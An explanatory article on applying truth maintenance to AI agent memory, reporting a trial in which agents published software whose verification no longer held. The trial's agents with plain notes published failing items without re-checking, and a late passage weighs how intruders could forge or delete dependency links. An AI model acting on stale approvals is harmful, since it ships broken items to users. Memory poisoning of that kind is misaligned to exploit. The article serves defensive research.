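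The system must also prevent beliefs from justifying each other in a loop. If the weekly summary and the handover file cite each other, each still appears to have a reason after the user's guess has been withdrawn. A truth maintenance system therefore accepts a belief only if its chain of reasons ends in something outside the loop, which is the same rule analysts need against circular reporting.

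A later version, which Johan de Kleer published in 1986, also helps count origins. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on, as *MemShift* (2026) explains in a review of older methods. The three backup records would all carry the label "the user's guess", so the agent would see that they had one origin.

Doyle later thought "reason maintenance" was a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". The system records which beliefs follow from which others, but it cannot check whether the initial beliefs are true.

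#### What changes when the beliefs are sentences

Doyle's program received its justifications from another program in a fixed form, but an agent's notes are sentences, and the connections between them have to be worked out. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agent memory, has a language model judge how new evidence bears on old notes, within fixed rules. The model can withdraw a note that still holds or keep one that no longer does. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains does not cancel a travel plan just because both concern travel, but a change of destination does cancel the hotel recommendation for the old city. TRACE therefore uses one step to propose possible conflicts freely and a second to check each one against the original words.

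Once the links exist, a program can follow them mechanically. The checker in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) uses them to find every recorded claim that depended on a withdrawn one, and leaves the others in place.

Repairing a summary that drew on a withdrawn note is harder than withdrawing the note. When a programmer changes one file, the build software can safely discard the old version of the program, because rebuilding it gives the same result every time. *MemShift* points out that this certainty makes discarding worthwhile. A language model that rewrites a weekly summary after losing one note may reword or drop other points, so it seems wise to withdraw the affected sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

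### A trial with verification results

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested the idea on an agent that publishes software and other items for a user. Before publishing an item, the agent can ask a verification service whether it passes, but each check costs something. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes too. In one history, the agent verified a library in session 1. The library used a model that the model's authors had signed with a certain key. In session 23 the user mentioned that the key had been revoked, and in session 29 the user asked the agent to publish the library.

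The agent's memory held the note "Library grouse v2 passed verification", which had been true in session 1. The warning mentioned only the key and the request mentioned only the library, so a search for one might not find the other. An agent with ordinary notes published the library.

The researchers' memory, Tether, adds one field to each verification result, which links to the exact versions of the items the result depends on. Whenever the agent reads its memory, software follows these links through the whole store. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the result as "unsettled" instead of "passed". The agent doesn't see the links, but when it sees an unsettled result, it runs a new check.

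The test covered 2,903 items in 60 generated worlds from software, research and manufacturing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the notes and made the decisions. The middle column covers items that had failed because of something they depended on.

| Memory | Failing items the agent published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain notes | 62% | 0.27 |
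| mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, the engine behind Zep | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain notes, all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. The checks it skipped were on items that no failure had affected, so the reduction would shrink in a setting where failures were constant. Withdrawing every earlier result after any failure was just as safe but required about a third more checks than Tether.

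A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent did not rely on them and checked most items again. With plain notes, the agent decided some failing items without checking them. It published 645 of the 657 such items where nothing about the failure was in view, and 199 of the 318 where a record of the failure was in view. Showing the agent more of its memory would therefore not be enough, because it often fails to connect the record of a failure to the item it is deciding on.

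Wang and colleagues also tried saving the withdrawn results permanently as "unsettled". This was less safe (2.0% against 0.3%), because the model that wrote later notes treated those entries as reports. Recomputing the consequences at each reading keeps the original record separate from what follows from it, just as intelligence analysts keep reports separate from assessments.

#### When nobody writes the reason down

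In the main test, the user stated what an item depended on in the session where the agent verified it, and the note-writing model recorded 99.8% of the links. When the user instead stated the dependencies in an earlier session, the model recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing items. When the user stated them in a later session, the model recorded 66% and the agent published 22.1%. The agent published 1 of the 370 failing items whose chain of links was complete, and 40 of the 81 that had a link missing.

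Results were worse with weaker models. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the notes, the agent published 30% of the failing items, compared with 78% for plain notes, because the model had missed either a link or the failure itself. With A-Mem, Graphiti or mem0, however, the same model checked almost everything and published almost no failing items.

People often mention a failure while asking for something else, and models sometimes leave it out of their notes. In a replay of 24 real security warnings about software written in the Go language, the agent with Tether published no affected item when the user forwarded the warning and asked for a new check, but it published two-thirds of the versions the warning covered when the user only mentioned it. Even a complete set of links doesn't help if nobody records that the first link has broken. The researchers advise an agent that must not make a single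 bad publication, and whose links are incomplete, to verify everything.

### Paying for the links

Storage is the smallest overhead. In Tether each link takes about 80 bytes, and together the links made up 11% of the store. Writing them gave the note-writing model 21% more text to process. The system used fewer tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure a model's work) than having no memory once a check took more than about 5,400 tokens. A laboratory test or a long security scan would easily exceed that, but opening a short backup log would not, so the agent might as well open the log every time.

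Missing links do more harm, and agents don't reliably supply them when asked. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents were instructed to name any shared belief that a claim relied on. Qwen's agents proposed 78 claims in the basic runs and named no shared beliefs. Software can record some of the missing links by logging which notes were in a model's context when it wrote a new one. Such a log would list too many notes, since a model that reads ten may use only one.

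When notes are withdrawn, extra links do much less harm than missing ones. When Wang and colleagues deleted 20% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 21% of the failing items. When they instead added about one false link for every five real ones, it published only 0.2% to 0.3%, but checks on unaffected items rose from 0.15 to 0.30 per item. An intruder who forges a link or falsely reports a failure can also do only limited harm, because Tether can lower a result from "passed" to "unsettled" but never raise one. The forgery causes unnecessary checks but doesn't get anything approved. An intruder who could delete links or forge a "passed" result would be more dangerous.

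Extra links cause a different problem when the software counts origins. If the log records that the note about the schedule file might also depend on the user's guess, the software will merge two real origins into one, and the agent will be less sure of the Sunday backup than it should be. The log could keep two kinds of link, "used" and "may have used". The software would follow both kinds when withdrawing a note, but only "used" links when counting origins. It would report the "may have used" links as a doubt: "two origins, possibly one." An agent that reads this before deleting anything can still ask Priya, as it could on Monday.
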